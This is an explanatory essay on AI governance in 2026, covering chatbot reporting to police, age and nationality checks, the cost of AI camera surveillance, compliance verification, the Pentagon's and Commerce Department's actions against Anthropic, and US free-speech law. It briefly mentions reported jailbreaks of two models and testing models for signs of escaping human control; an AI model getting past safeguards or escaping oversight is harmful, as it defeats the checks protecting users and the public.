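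The threat of legislation pressured OpenAI to report more users, and the government asked it to review old cases. There were good reasons for both. Eight people had died in the shooting, and a human reviewer had already seen warning signs, so police would not have been searching conversations at random. But nobody has shown that a referral would have prevented the shooting, and a company blamed only for failing to report will tend to report too many people. A reporting law could at least set a public threshold for reporting, which informal pressure does not.

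The dispute was still unresolved in the autumn. In September, British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to make AI accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* (2026). In October, OpenAI challenged an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the case, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). OpenAI was therefore under pressure both to tell the police more and to let a privacy regulator examine how it had handled the information.

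### Why some rules require everyone to prove who they are

A rule that excludes children or foreigners requires checks on adults and citizens too, because an excluded person can claim to be eligible. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models. The company had no reliable way to verify nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone's access to both models.

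With time to prepare, the company might have asked all its customers for passports, but that would have missed the many people who use a model through another company's software. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised businesses that such a rule could cover internal tools, automated agents and foreign employees. An employer might therefore have to sort its staff by nationality before letting them use a program that sends requests to the model.

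Age limits also create a risk of surveillance. Britain plans to ban children under 16 from major social media platforms by spring 2027. The Eternally Radical Idea's *The online ‘safety’ trap* argues that platforms can't exclude 15-year-olds without checking everybody's age. It warns that this could end anonymity for adults, including whistleblowers and dissidents. A similar rule for chatbots could link a person's passport to their questions about an illness or a violent husband.

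The danger is smaller if an age check doesn't reveal the person's name. A bank or government office that already knows someone's age could issue a digital credential, which their phone would use to prove to the chatbot company that they are over 16 without revealing anything else. But people without suitable documents could still lose access, and the system protects anonymity only if the issuer can't see where people use their credentials.

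### When watching people becomes cheap

Even if companies never scanned a conversation for safety, AI would make other kinds of surveillance easier. Governments already hold or can buy large amounts of data about people's movements and purchases, but have lacked the staff to study most of it. In an interview with Mounk, Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, said that American national security law doesn't count analysing this data as surveillance. Assigning a human analyst to an ordinary family is too expensive, but using an AI agent instead may cost almost nothing.

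Dwarkesh Patel estimated on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI could process footage from every surveillance camera in America for about $30 billion a year. He assumed 100 million cameras, one frame every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens (the units a model divides its input into) per frame, and a price of 10 cents per million tokens. Each camera would produce about 3.15 million frames a year, which would cost $315 to process, or $31.5 billion for all 100 million cameras.

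Human observers would cost far more. If one person could watch 20 screens, watching the same cameras around the clock would take 5 million people at a time, or 21 million employees working 40-hour weeks. At $40,000 each, their wages would total $840 billion a year, about 27 times the cost of the AI.

Patel's figure covers only the cost of having a model read the images. A government would also have to obtain the footage, much of which belongs to shops and homeowners, and pay to transmit and store it. One frame every ten seconds would miss many events, and matching a face to a name across cameras would take more work. But a government doesn't need every camera. At the same price per camera, it could monitor a million cameras near stations, courthouses and protest sites for $315 million.

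The price may also fall quickly. Patel assumes that a given level of AI ability becomes ten times cheaper each year, which would reduce the national cost to $315 million after two years. If the price fell only threefold a year, the cost would still drop to about $390 million after four years. Either sum is small for the US government, so his conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact rate. Law and companies' willingness to help therefore become more important limits than money. Anthropic's refusal to allow mass domestic surveillance shows that a company can withhold at least its own model.

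Democracies already use AI surveillance for purposes that have nothing to do with AI safety. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six systems, including an American network of licence-plate readers, British facial recognition vans and a Chinese police platform. It found some of the same weaknesses in democratic and authoritarian countries, such as users who ignored the rules on human oversight. The six systems were chosen partly because enough public information about them existed, so they can't show how common these weaknesses are. But they do show that a government can build surveillance tools without access to anyone's chatbot.

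### Bostrom's argument for watching everyone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the most extreme case for surveillance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared inventions to balls drawn from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but a future one might by default destroy the civilisation that discovered it. He imagined that physicists had found how to make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and an electric current. Governments could not have controlled such common materials, and a few of the millions of people able to make the weapon would have wanted to use it.

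Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states have limited ability to stop crimes before they happen, there is no effective global governance, and people's motives vary so widely that some would choose destruction. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, the most relevant remedy would be preventive policing good enough to stop nearly every attempt.

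Ordinary policing would fail if many people could build sufficiently destructive weapons. Suppose a million people can each build a weapon that destroys a city, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of attempting an attack in a given year. The world should then expect one attempt a year. If police stopped 99% of attempts, there would still be about one attack a century, which might be tolerable if the weapon destroyed a city but not if it could end civilisation.

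Bostrom therefore imagined a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI would examine the recordings and send suspicious ones to human officers. He acknowledged that such a system could help a despot, and he did not claim that the hypothesis was true or recommend building the system now.

One objection is that the argument depends on a cheap, devastating weapon that is impossible to defend against. AI may not provide one, since practical obstacles may still stop novices from making biological weapons. If an attacker still needs unusual materials, a government can monitor a few suppliers instead of the whole population.

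Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in *My techno-optimism* (2023) for speeding up technologies that favour defence, such as better protection against airborne disease and more secure software. Vaccines and clean indoor air protect people even when nobody has identified the attacker. Bostrom could reply that some weapons may have no defence, and that defences against others may arrive too late.

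The panopticon could itself cause a lasting catastrophe, which is the objection closest to civil liberties. A ruler who sees every meeting can prevent an opposition from forming, so citizens might never reverse the decision to build the panopticon. Near-total monitoring makes sense only if the risk it removes is greater than the risk it creates, and Bostrom's thought experiment gives no way to estimate either probability. The thought experiment also gives little support to scanning chatbots alone, because a determined attacker could run an open-weight model on a private computer.

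### Proving compliance without exposing the data

Engineers have proposed ways for a government to check whether a developer is following a rule without seeing the developer's data. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, suggested that AI chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights they hold, a short code that changes if the weights change but doesn't reveal them. Inspectors would collect fingerprints from a sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a training record that accounts for them. Inspectors could then rerun parts of the recorded training on computers both sides trust to confirm how large the training run was, without taking away the data or the model.

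This remains a proposal for frontier training. It would need suitable chip software, inspections and a way to find chips that the developer had hidden. The components are further along. Engineers have demonstrated location checks on H100 chips, and those chips can already certify what software is running while hiding the data from the data centre's operator. But such certificates depend on trusting the chip's maker, and attackers with physical access have defeated similar protections.

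A zero-knowledge proof would require less trust. It proves mathematically that a calculation was carried out correctly, without revealing anything else about the inputs. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) took less than 15 minutes to generate a proof that a language model with 13 billion weights had produced a given result. A regulator could use this to check that a company was running the model it had submitted for testing, without seeing the weights.

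Proving how someone trained a model is much harder. The method in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for a network with 10 million parameters. At that speed, 100,000 steps would take nearly three years. Frontier models are many thousands of times larger, so developers can't yet use the method on the models that governments most want to check.

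These techniques suit rules about chips and training because the regulator only needs to check something narrow, such as whether a training run stayed below 10²⁵ operations. They help less with monitoring users. A company could scan conversations with a classifier, delete those it didn't flag, and prove that it had used the approved classifier. Someone would still have to read the flagged conversations, since a classifier can't reliably distinguish a novelist writing about a murder from someone planning one. The proof would also be just as valid if officials had approved a classifier that looked for dissent.

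Some companies are developing ways to run a model on encrypted text, so that the provider never sees the user's question. This would keep the questions of a patient or a dissident private from both the provider and the government, but it would also stop the provider from noticing a user who was planning a massacre.

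## What happened when the US government acted against Anthropic in 2026?

In 2026 the US government twice used national security powers against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In March the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from military supply chains after the company refused to drop two limits on how the armed forces could use Claude. In June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut both models down for everyone. Court records and a leaked letter show in some detail what officials did, but people still disagree about why.

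### Two limits the Pentagon would not accept

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's rules for military users permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human control.

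In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions on the use of Claude with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and lethal weapons. Amodei argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee, and that Claude could not yet control lethal weapons reliably. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

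The Pentagon objected to a private company deciding which lawful operations its software would support. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit appeals court, argued that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. No commander would want to depend on that call during an attack. But Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond those limits.

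On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a company from sensitive systems. He also mentioned the Defense Production Act, which he could use to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

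At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called the company a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed him to impose that wider boycott.

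Agencies with no part in the dispute, including the one that oversees mortgage finance, obeyed at once. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and the company estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

Michael wrote a four-page memo afterwards, on March 2, explaining why Anthropic was dangerous, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The commentator thezvi quotes more of the email in *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*. Michael's only remaining demand was that a clause on bulk data collection say "in accordance with" instead of "only as permitted under".

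### One label under two laws

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes. Congress passed the older one in 2010 because it feared that hostile suppliers could plant faulty or malicious code in military systems. The newer one, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, has similar wording, but a few differences proved decisive. Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts on March 9.

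| | 2010 law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Feared conduct | Sabotaging a system, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert[ing]" it | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data, or "otherwise manipulat[ing]" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
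| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the government, 2 to 1, September 25 |

### Judge Lin finds retaliation

Judge Lin provisionally blocked the measures on March 26, 17 days after Anthropic sued. She rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it (AP, 2026). The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and it then had four months to improve its evidence. At a hearing in July, Lin said the record had, if anything, "gotten worse for the government" (FedScoop, *Record ‘has gotten worse for the government’ in Anthropic dispute, judge says*).

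Her final ruling, on August 27, found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. To prove retaliation, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win if it shows that it would have done the same thing anyway.

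Lin relied largely on the officials' own words as evidence of motive. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Nobody in the government had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

The officials also had not acted as though they feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic's services days before he excluded the company, and Michael was still negotiating with it after the designation. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using the model. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of a critic.

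She also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no formal notice and no chance to answer the evidence. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot access a model running on military systems, and that to update Claude it has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon tests before using. In court the government stopped defending the claim about interference during an operation. It might not have made the claim if it had met with Anthropic's engineers before the designation.

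The designation also did not meet the requirements of the 2010 law. Lin read the law as aimed at covert acts, but Anthropic had openly insisted on a contract term. The law also requires the defence secretary to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical notices that discussed no such measures.

The penalties Lin held unlawful went well beyond ending a contract. She did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude, and said it was free to choose another supplier. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers.

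### The D.C. Circuit reads "manipulate"

The judges in Washington were more cautious. On April 8 they refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while they considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military technology during an active conflict. They agreed to hear the case quickly, but Anthropic still waited 200 days for a ruling after filing.

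Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the exclusion on September 25, relying mainly on the word "manipulate". According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, they applied the word to Anthropic's training of Claude to decline certain tasks because the training changes how the product works. They held that a supplier's motive does not matter under the 2018 law. They accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive under the narrower 2010 law, so the two courts' readings of the statutes do not conflict.

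Katsas wrote that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage" as expected, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. This concern makes practical sense, since people under missile attack are no better off if the software failed on principle. Katsas also cited a dispute about whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation.

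The evidence for this danger was weaker than the argument for it. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that Anthropic had already resolved the refusals that the court cited. According to the California record, one such refusal occurred when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude rather than the government one. An Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about Claude's use in the overseas operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

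The majority also accepted that no milder measure would do. Reviewing each military system separately would have been slow and uncertain, so Hegseth could choose a "clean break". He had declared an urgent national security interest, and the judges held that a chance to object afterwards gave Anthropic enough due process. They doubted that the label had hurt the company much, because its reported valuation had since risen above $900 billion. That valuation is weak evidence of what the full set of measures would have done, because Lin had blocked most of them within a month.

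Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "otherwise manipulate" in light of the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and concluded that Congress meant deceptive or subversive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". She did not decide the free-speech question because, in her view, the statute did not authorise the exclusion.

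Her warning is well founded. National Law Review's lawyers think the ruling could cover any software company that can push updates or cut off a customer who does not pay. The ruling matters even more for AI because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If that training counts as manipulation, the Pentagon could treat almost any aligned model as a supply-chain risk, and whether a developer avoided that label would depend on whether officials accepted its models' refusals.

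Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. The company argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). On November 18 the government replied that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not announced a decision by early December.

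In the meantime, both rulings stand. National Law Review reported that Lin had made her injunction permanent and that nothing further had happened in the California case. But military contractors must still keep Claude out of covered work, because one valid designation is enough for the Pentagon to exclude it.

### Why the courts disagreed about motive

The judges disagreed about free speech. Katsas accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but he saw no causal connection between the advocacy and the exclusion. In a passage quoted by Reason, he pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon had still awarded it a $200 million contract. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. It acted against the company only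 when Amodei refused the contract term. Katsas thought that Hegseth's insults were a poor guide to whether the decision was lawful, and that even the post containing them was mainly about access to Claude.

That timeline is good evidence that the Pentagon did not punish Anthropic for its general views, but much weaker evidence about the final week. Amodei refused the term in a public statement, so officials received the refusal and the criticism together, and the dates cannot show which provoked the response.

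Michael's memo suggests that both Anthropic's contract terms and its conduct in the press motivated the government, because it lists both among the causes of the growing risk. When officials have mixed motives, the result can depend on which side has to prove what. Lin required the government to show that it would have imposed the same measures on a company that had refused without speaking publicly, and the government could not do so. Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the exclusion.

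The courts were also judging different measures. Katsas reviewed Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, which a refused contract term could explain by itself. Lin also reviewed a government-wide ban and a boycott by private companies. A disagreement about weapons does not explain why a mortgage regulator had to stop using Claude, or why a firm that sells boots to the army could not use it in its accounts department. A wish to punish Anthropic explains those measures better than it explains the exclusion.

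As in the Eyes Up case, the evidence of motive was strong largely because officials had announced their reasons in public.

### The letter of June 12

On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a confidential letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could access Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreign nationals abroad and those in the United States who were not lawful residents. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models that day.

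Export lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. Normally the government publishes a list of goods that need an export licence. An "is informed" letter instead tells one company privately that a particular transaction now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce often sends such letters to makers of semiconductors and chip-making equipment, to stop sales to particular Chinese customers before a public rule is ready. Secrecy helps there because a smuggler who learns of a coming restriction can stock up. Those letters typically name a few suspect buyers, but this one covered nearly everyone outside the United States.

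The government did not publicly explain the letter. Anthropic said officials were worried about reported ways to jailbreak the models. It called the weaknesses minor and said they were also present in other companies' models. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but officials published no evidence to the contrary.

Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found that the letter fitted its legal basis poorly. Commerce cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied the restriction to foreigners from all countries. It did not say which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Commerce also cited a law closer to the apparent concern, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

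A ban based on nationality was an odd remedy for a jailbreak. American criminals can bypass a safeguard as easily as foreign criminals can, and they would have kept access if Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality. The ban makes more sense if officials mainly feared foreign intelligence services, though those services can recruit Americans or use American accounts.

The Commerce Department withdrew the letter on June 30, after 18 days. The letter may have done some good if it led Anthropic to tighten the classifiers that screen requests to Fable 5 for hacking. Without a published account of the danger, outsiders can't tell whether the change fixed a serious flaw or only satisfied an official.

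### Is a chatbot's answer an export?

The Commerce Department can require an export licence only for an export, and lawyers disagree about whether using a model over the internet counts as one. When a student in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the student receives text, but the weights needed to run the model independently stay in a data centre.

The export rules are also hard to apply to foreigners inside the United States. Under the "deemed exports" rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the country has legally exported it to that person's country. A foreign engineer at Anthropic who handles the weights probably receives such a release. But under a 2016 rule, potential access to technology does not count as a release, because the person has to learn something about the technology itself. Commerce had also treated cloud computing as a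 service outside the export rules, and chatting with a model looks much more like renting a computer than receiving its blueprints.

Commerce's best counterargument is based on distillation, which means training a smaller model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic itself has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of using this method to copy its models' abilities. Someone who can copy much of the technology behind a model by asking it questions has arguably received that technology.

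However, export law already deals with a similar problem in a way that does not help Commerce. Programmers write source code, which a machine translates into object code that people can hardly read. An expert can, with much effort, work back from object code to something like the source, but the deemed-export rule still doesn't cover object code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make an ordinary conversation a controlled release. Distillation also takes a huge number of questions, so a limit on heavy users would address it without affecting the student in Toronto.

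Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, suggested a narrower theory under which an answer could itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a controlled item, such as a weapon component. This avoids the problem of release, because the user plainly receives the answer. But the letter restricted the two models as a whole, including their help with recipes and homework.

The company Legion Legaltech sued the government in Washington on June 23. It argued that using a model in the cloud does not release the model's technology. It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from the president's emergency economic powers so that the government cannot use sanctions to stop Americans from exchanging books and films with foreigners. The Commerce Department had relied on a different statute, which weakens the second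 argument, but its regulations contain a similar exception for software that is already widely available.

Commerce withdrew the letter a week later, which removed the most pressing reason for a judge to rule on it. The government could therefore send the same kind of letter to another company, which would have no clear ruling to rely on.

### How the two procedures compare

| Question | Supply-chain designation | Export letter |
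|---|---|---|
| Was there a published rule? | Two statutes, neither of which mentions refusing a contract term | General export rules, but none on access to AI models |
| Did the company get notice? | A verbal threat three days earlier, but no formal notice | None |
| Did officials give reasons? | A four-page memo, which Anthropic first saw after suing | Legal citations, with no public account of the danger |
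| Could the company fix the problem first? | Only by accepting the Pentagon's terms | No |
| Was there quick independent review? | A provisional ruling in 17 days in California, and a final one after 200 days in Washington | No ruling before the withdrawal |
| Did the measure fit the danger? | Partly for military systems, but not for the wider boycott | Partly for foreign attackers, but not for foreigners in general |

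The government's best answer to this poor record is that emergencies do not allow for ordinary procedure. The United States was fighting Iran in March, and if Claude might have refused an order in combat, every week of hearings would have put soldiers at risk. If a jailbreak had turned Fable 5 into a tool for attacking power grids, publishing the details would have shown other people how to do the same. The Pentagon also could not protect itself merely by ending its own contract, because other suppliers had built Claude into their products.

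These are serious reasons, but officials' conduct undercuts some of them. The Pentagon gave itself six months to phase Claude out, so it was evidently willing to rely on the model during the war. It later filed its entire case file on the public docket, which suggests that it had no need to keep the memo secret from Anthropic. As for other suppliers, Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded companies, and that Michael never mentioned the problem in his memo. Urgency is a better defence of the June letter, because a model on public sale can do harm within hours. Even so, officials could have given Anthropic a confidential explanation and a day to respond.

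Critics can argue that the designation's effect on other companies and AI experts will outlast the harm to Anthropic. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies warned that the designation would discourage experts from discussing the dangers of their own technology. If engineers keep quiet about a model's weaknesses for fear of angering the Pentagon, the government will know less about the risks it is trying to control.

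### Powers that came from elsewhere

Hegseth used existing procurement statutes and Commerce used export controls, neither of which is an AI safety law. The cases are therefore strong evidence that officials can already do great damage to an AI developer, but only indirect evidence of how they would use a safety law.

In the Pentagon dispute, the government was trying to remove safety limits, while Anthropic insisted that Claude should not watch Americans or kill people without human supervision. People who fear state surveillance have good reason to be troubled by the case, but it does not show safety regulators overreaching. The export letter is closer to an example of such overreach, because officials apparently acted on a safety concern about jailbreaks. It resembles the emergency recalls some safety advocates want, but it lacks the published grounds and right of appeal that a statute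 could provide.

Some commentators suspected that Commerce had singled out Anthropic because of its quarrel with the Pentagon. Just Security noted that suspicion and saw no clear reason for Commerce to act against Anthropic's models alone. But nobody has produced a document linking the two cases, and the White House had been discussing joint work on Mythos only two months before the letter.

The cases also provide little evidence about companies that give in. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Perhaps they had none, or perhaps they had seen what could happen to them if they objected. When a company accepts a demand in private, there is no lawsuit, and so no record for a judge to examine.

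## What does free-speech law allow governments to restrict?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits how the government may interfere with speech, whether through a statute, an export rule or a phone call. It does not restrict companies, so an AI developer may train its models to refuse any topic. When a government rule depends on the content of speech, judges apply "strict scrutiny". The government must show that the rule serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary, and usually fails. When the rule targets something other than the message, such as the volume of a loudspeaker, judges apply the milder "intermediate scrutiny", which requires an important interest and a reasonably close fit. Much of the legal argument over AI safety is about which test applies.

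### Dangerous knowledge

In June 1971 The New York Times began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, and the government asked the courts to stop it. The Supreme Court refused, by six votes to three, 17 days after the first article. All nine justices wrote separately, so the case set no single test, but lawyers often rely on Justice Potter Stewart's opinion. He would have required proof that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. The Court did not decide whether the government could have prosecuted the newspapers afterwards, or whether it could have won if Congress had passed a law authorising courts to block publication.

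In 1979 a federal judge blocked The Progressive, a political magazine in Wisconsin, from publishing an article by Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced it together from public documents, interviews and tours of weapons plants. The government argued that the Atomic Energy Act made information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thought of it. Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but he found that it could help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner. He feared that wrongly ruling for the magazine could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He said the Pentagon Papers were different because they described past events and no statute had authorised an order against them.

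The magazine appealed. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter containing similar material, and the government dropped the case the next day. No higher court ruled on Warren's order, so other judges do not have to follow it.

The case is still the closest precedent for a rule against AI help with weapons of mass destruction. It also shows why such a rule may not work for long. Once an open-weight model gives the same instructions, silencing one company achieves little. Morland also showed that someone can assemble a secret from public information, something language models do well. California's SB 53 excludes information that is already public in a similar form, but a judge might have to decide whether a hundred separate papers are similar to one answer that combines them.

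### Code as speech

The American government has already tried to license the publication of software. In the 1990s its export rules treated strong encryption as a weapon. When Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he had devised, including its source code, the State Department told him he needed an arms exporter's licence.

In 1999 a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. The export rules gave officials wide discretion to refuse a licence, with no firm deadline and no court review. The majority expressed no view on object code, the version that machines run. The *Bernstein* opinion is famous but not binding, because the full court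 withdrew it to rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before a hearing took place.

The Commerce Department let Peter Junger, who taught a course on computers and the law in Ohio, export a printed book chapter containing an encryption program, but not the same program in electronic form. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But code also makes computers do things, and the court said rules aimed at that function need only pass intermediate scrutiny. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules passed.

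Under the relaxed rules of January 2000, anyone could publish encryption source code online without a licence after sending the government a copy or the web address. The lawsuits contributed to this change, but so did software companies, which had lobbied for it because they could not sell products that their foreign competitors were selling.

A year later, another appeals court showed that the government can still regulate a program's function. A magazine had posted DeCSS, a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, and film studios obtained a court order against the posting. The Second Circuit accepted that the program was speech but upheld the order because the law targeted the program's ability to unlock DVDs rather than the information it conveyed to readers.

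Byrne, the lawyer who responded to Amodei, claims that American law generally protects software development unless the developer intends to commit or assist a crime. That is a fair reading of the encryption cases about publishing source code, but it is too broad when applied to rules about what software does. The cases don't settle the status of a model's weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody can read as an explanation. A scientist who publishes weights for others to study has a stronger free-speech claim than a company that sells access to a model but keeps its weights secret.

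### What a lawful permit would need

Prior restraint can be lawful if the procedure is strict enough. Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed a film without first submitting it to Maryland's censors. The state admitted that it would have approved the film, but convicted him anyway. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the Supreme Court overturned the conviction and set three conditions for a system that censors films in advance:

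1. The censor must go to court to stop a film, and must prove there that the law does not protect it.
2. Any restraint before the court's decision must last only a short, fixed time.
3. The court must decide promptly.

Suppose Congress forbids the release of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations until an agency has tested it for help with biological weapons, skill at cyberattacks and signs of escaping human control. If free-speech law put the burden of proof on the agency, it would have to sue the developer and prove the danger in order to block a model. Drug companies, by contrast, have to prove that their products are safe. This difference could decide many cases, because in 2025 several AI developers could not rule out that their new models would help a novice make a biological weapon. An agency could reject such a model if the developer had to prove safety, but probably not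 if the agency had to prove danger.

The time limit might be 30 days, after which the developer could release the model unless the agency had gone to court. An official could not delay a model critical of the government by asking for more tests, because they would not extend the limit. Congress could take the deadline for the court from a 1971 case about customs officers who seized obscene imports, in which the Supreme Court allowed 60 days to complete the court proceedings. The longest possible delay would then be 90 days, which is expensive for a developer but can be planned for. The judge would also need access to the agency's test results, even if they were classified.

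A licensing law might not have to meet all these conditions. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that Chicago could require permits for large gatherings in parks without following *Freedman*'s full procedure, because the permits did not depend on what anyone planned to say. The city needed only clear standards and a way to appeal to a court. A licence that tested only whether a model could break into computers might be treated the same way, but one that examined the model's answers about viruses would look more like film censorship.

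### Persuasion and coercion

Officials can avoid these procedures by asking a company to restrict speech voluntarily. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled on the actions of a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban books, but its letters mentioned that it could recommend prosecution, and police visited one distributor to ask what he had done about the lists. He stopped selling the books. The Court called this unconstitutional informal censorship, since people do not lightly ignore officials' "thinly veiled threats". Judge Alonso used the same phrase in the Eyes Up case in 2026.

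Officials may criticise a company and try to change its mind. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association claimed that Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers in New York, had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this would be coercion if the NRA could prove it. To tell persuasion from coercion, judges consider the official's power over the company, the wording and tone of the message, whether it mentioned consequences, and how the company understood it.

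An official who shows a developer that its model explains how to make a nerve agent, and asks for a better filter, is using persuasion. Asking for gentler answers about the president while mentioning the company's pending export licence is coercion. A request with no threat attached falls between the two when everyone knows the official can delay the company's next release.

A plaintiff who wins on the free-speech principle may still receive no compensation. In July 2025 an appeals court dismissed the NRA's claim for damages against Vullo because the law had not been clear enough in 2018 for her to know that she was breaking it.

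Standing is the harder problem for users. A person can sue only over a real injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that two states and five social-media users lacked standing to challenge federal pressure on social-media companies. The companies had begun removing similar posts before much of the pressure, so the plaintiffs could not link particular removals to particular officials. To get an order against future pressure, they also had to show that such pressure was likely to affect them again soon.

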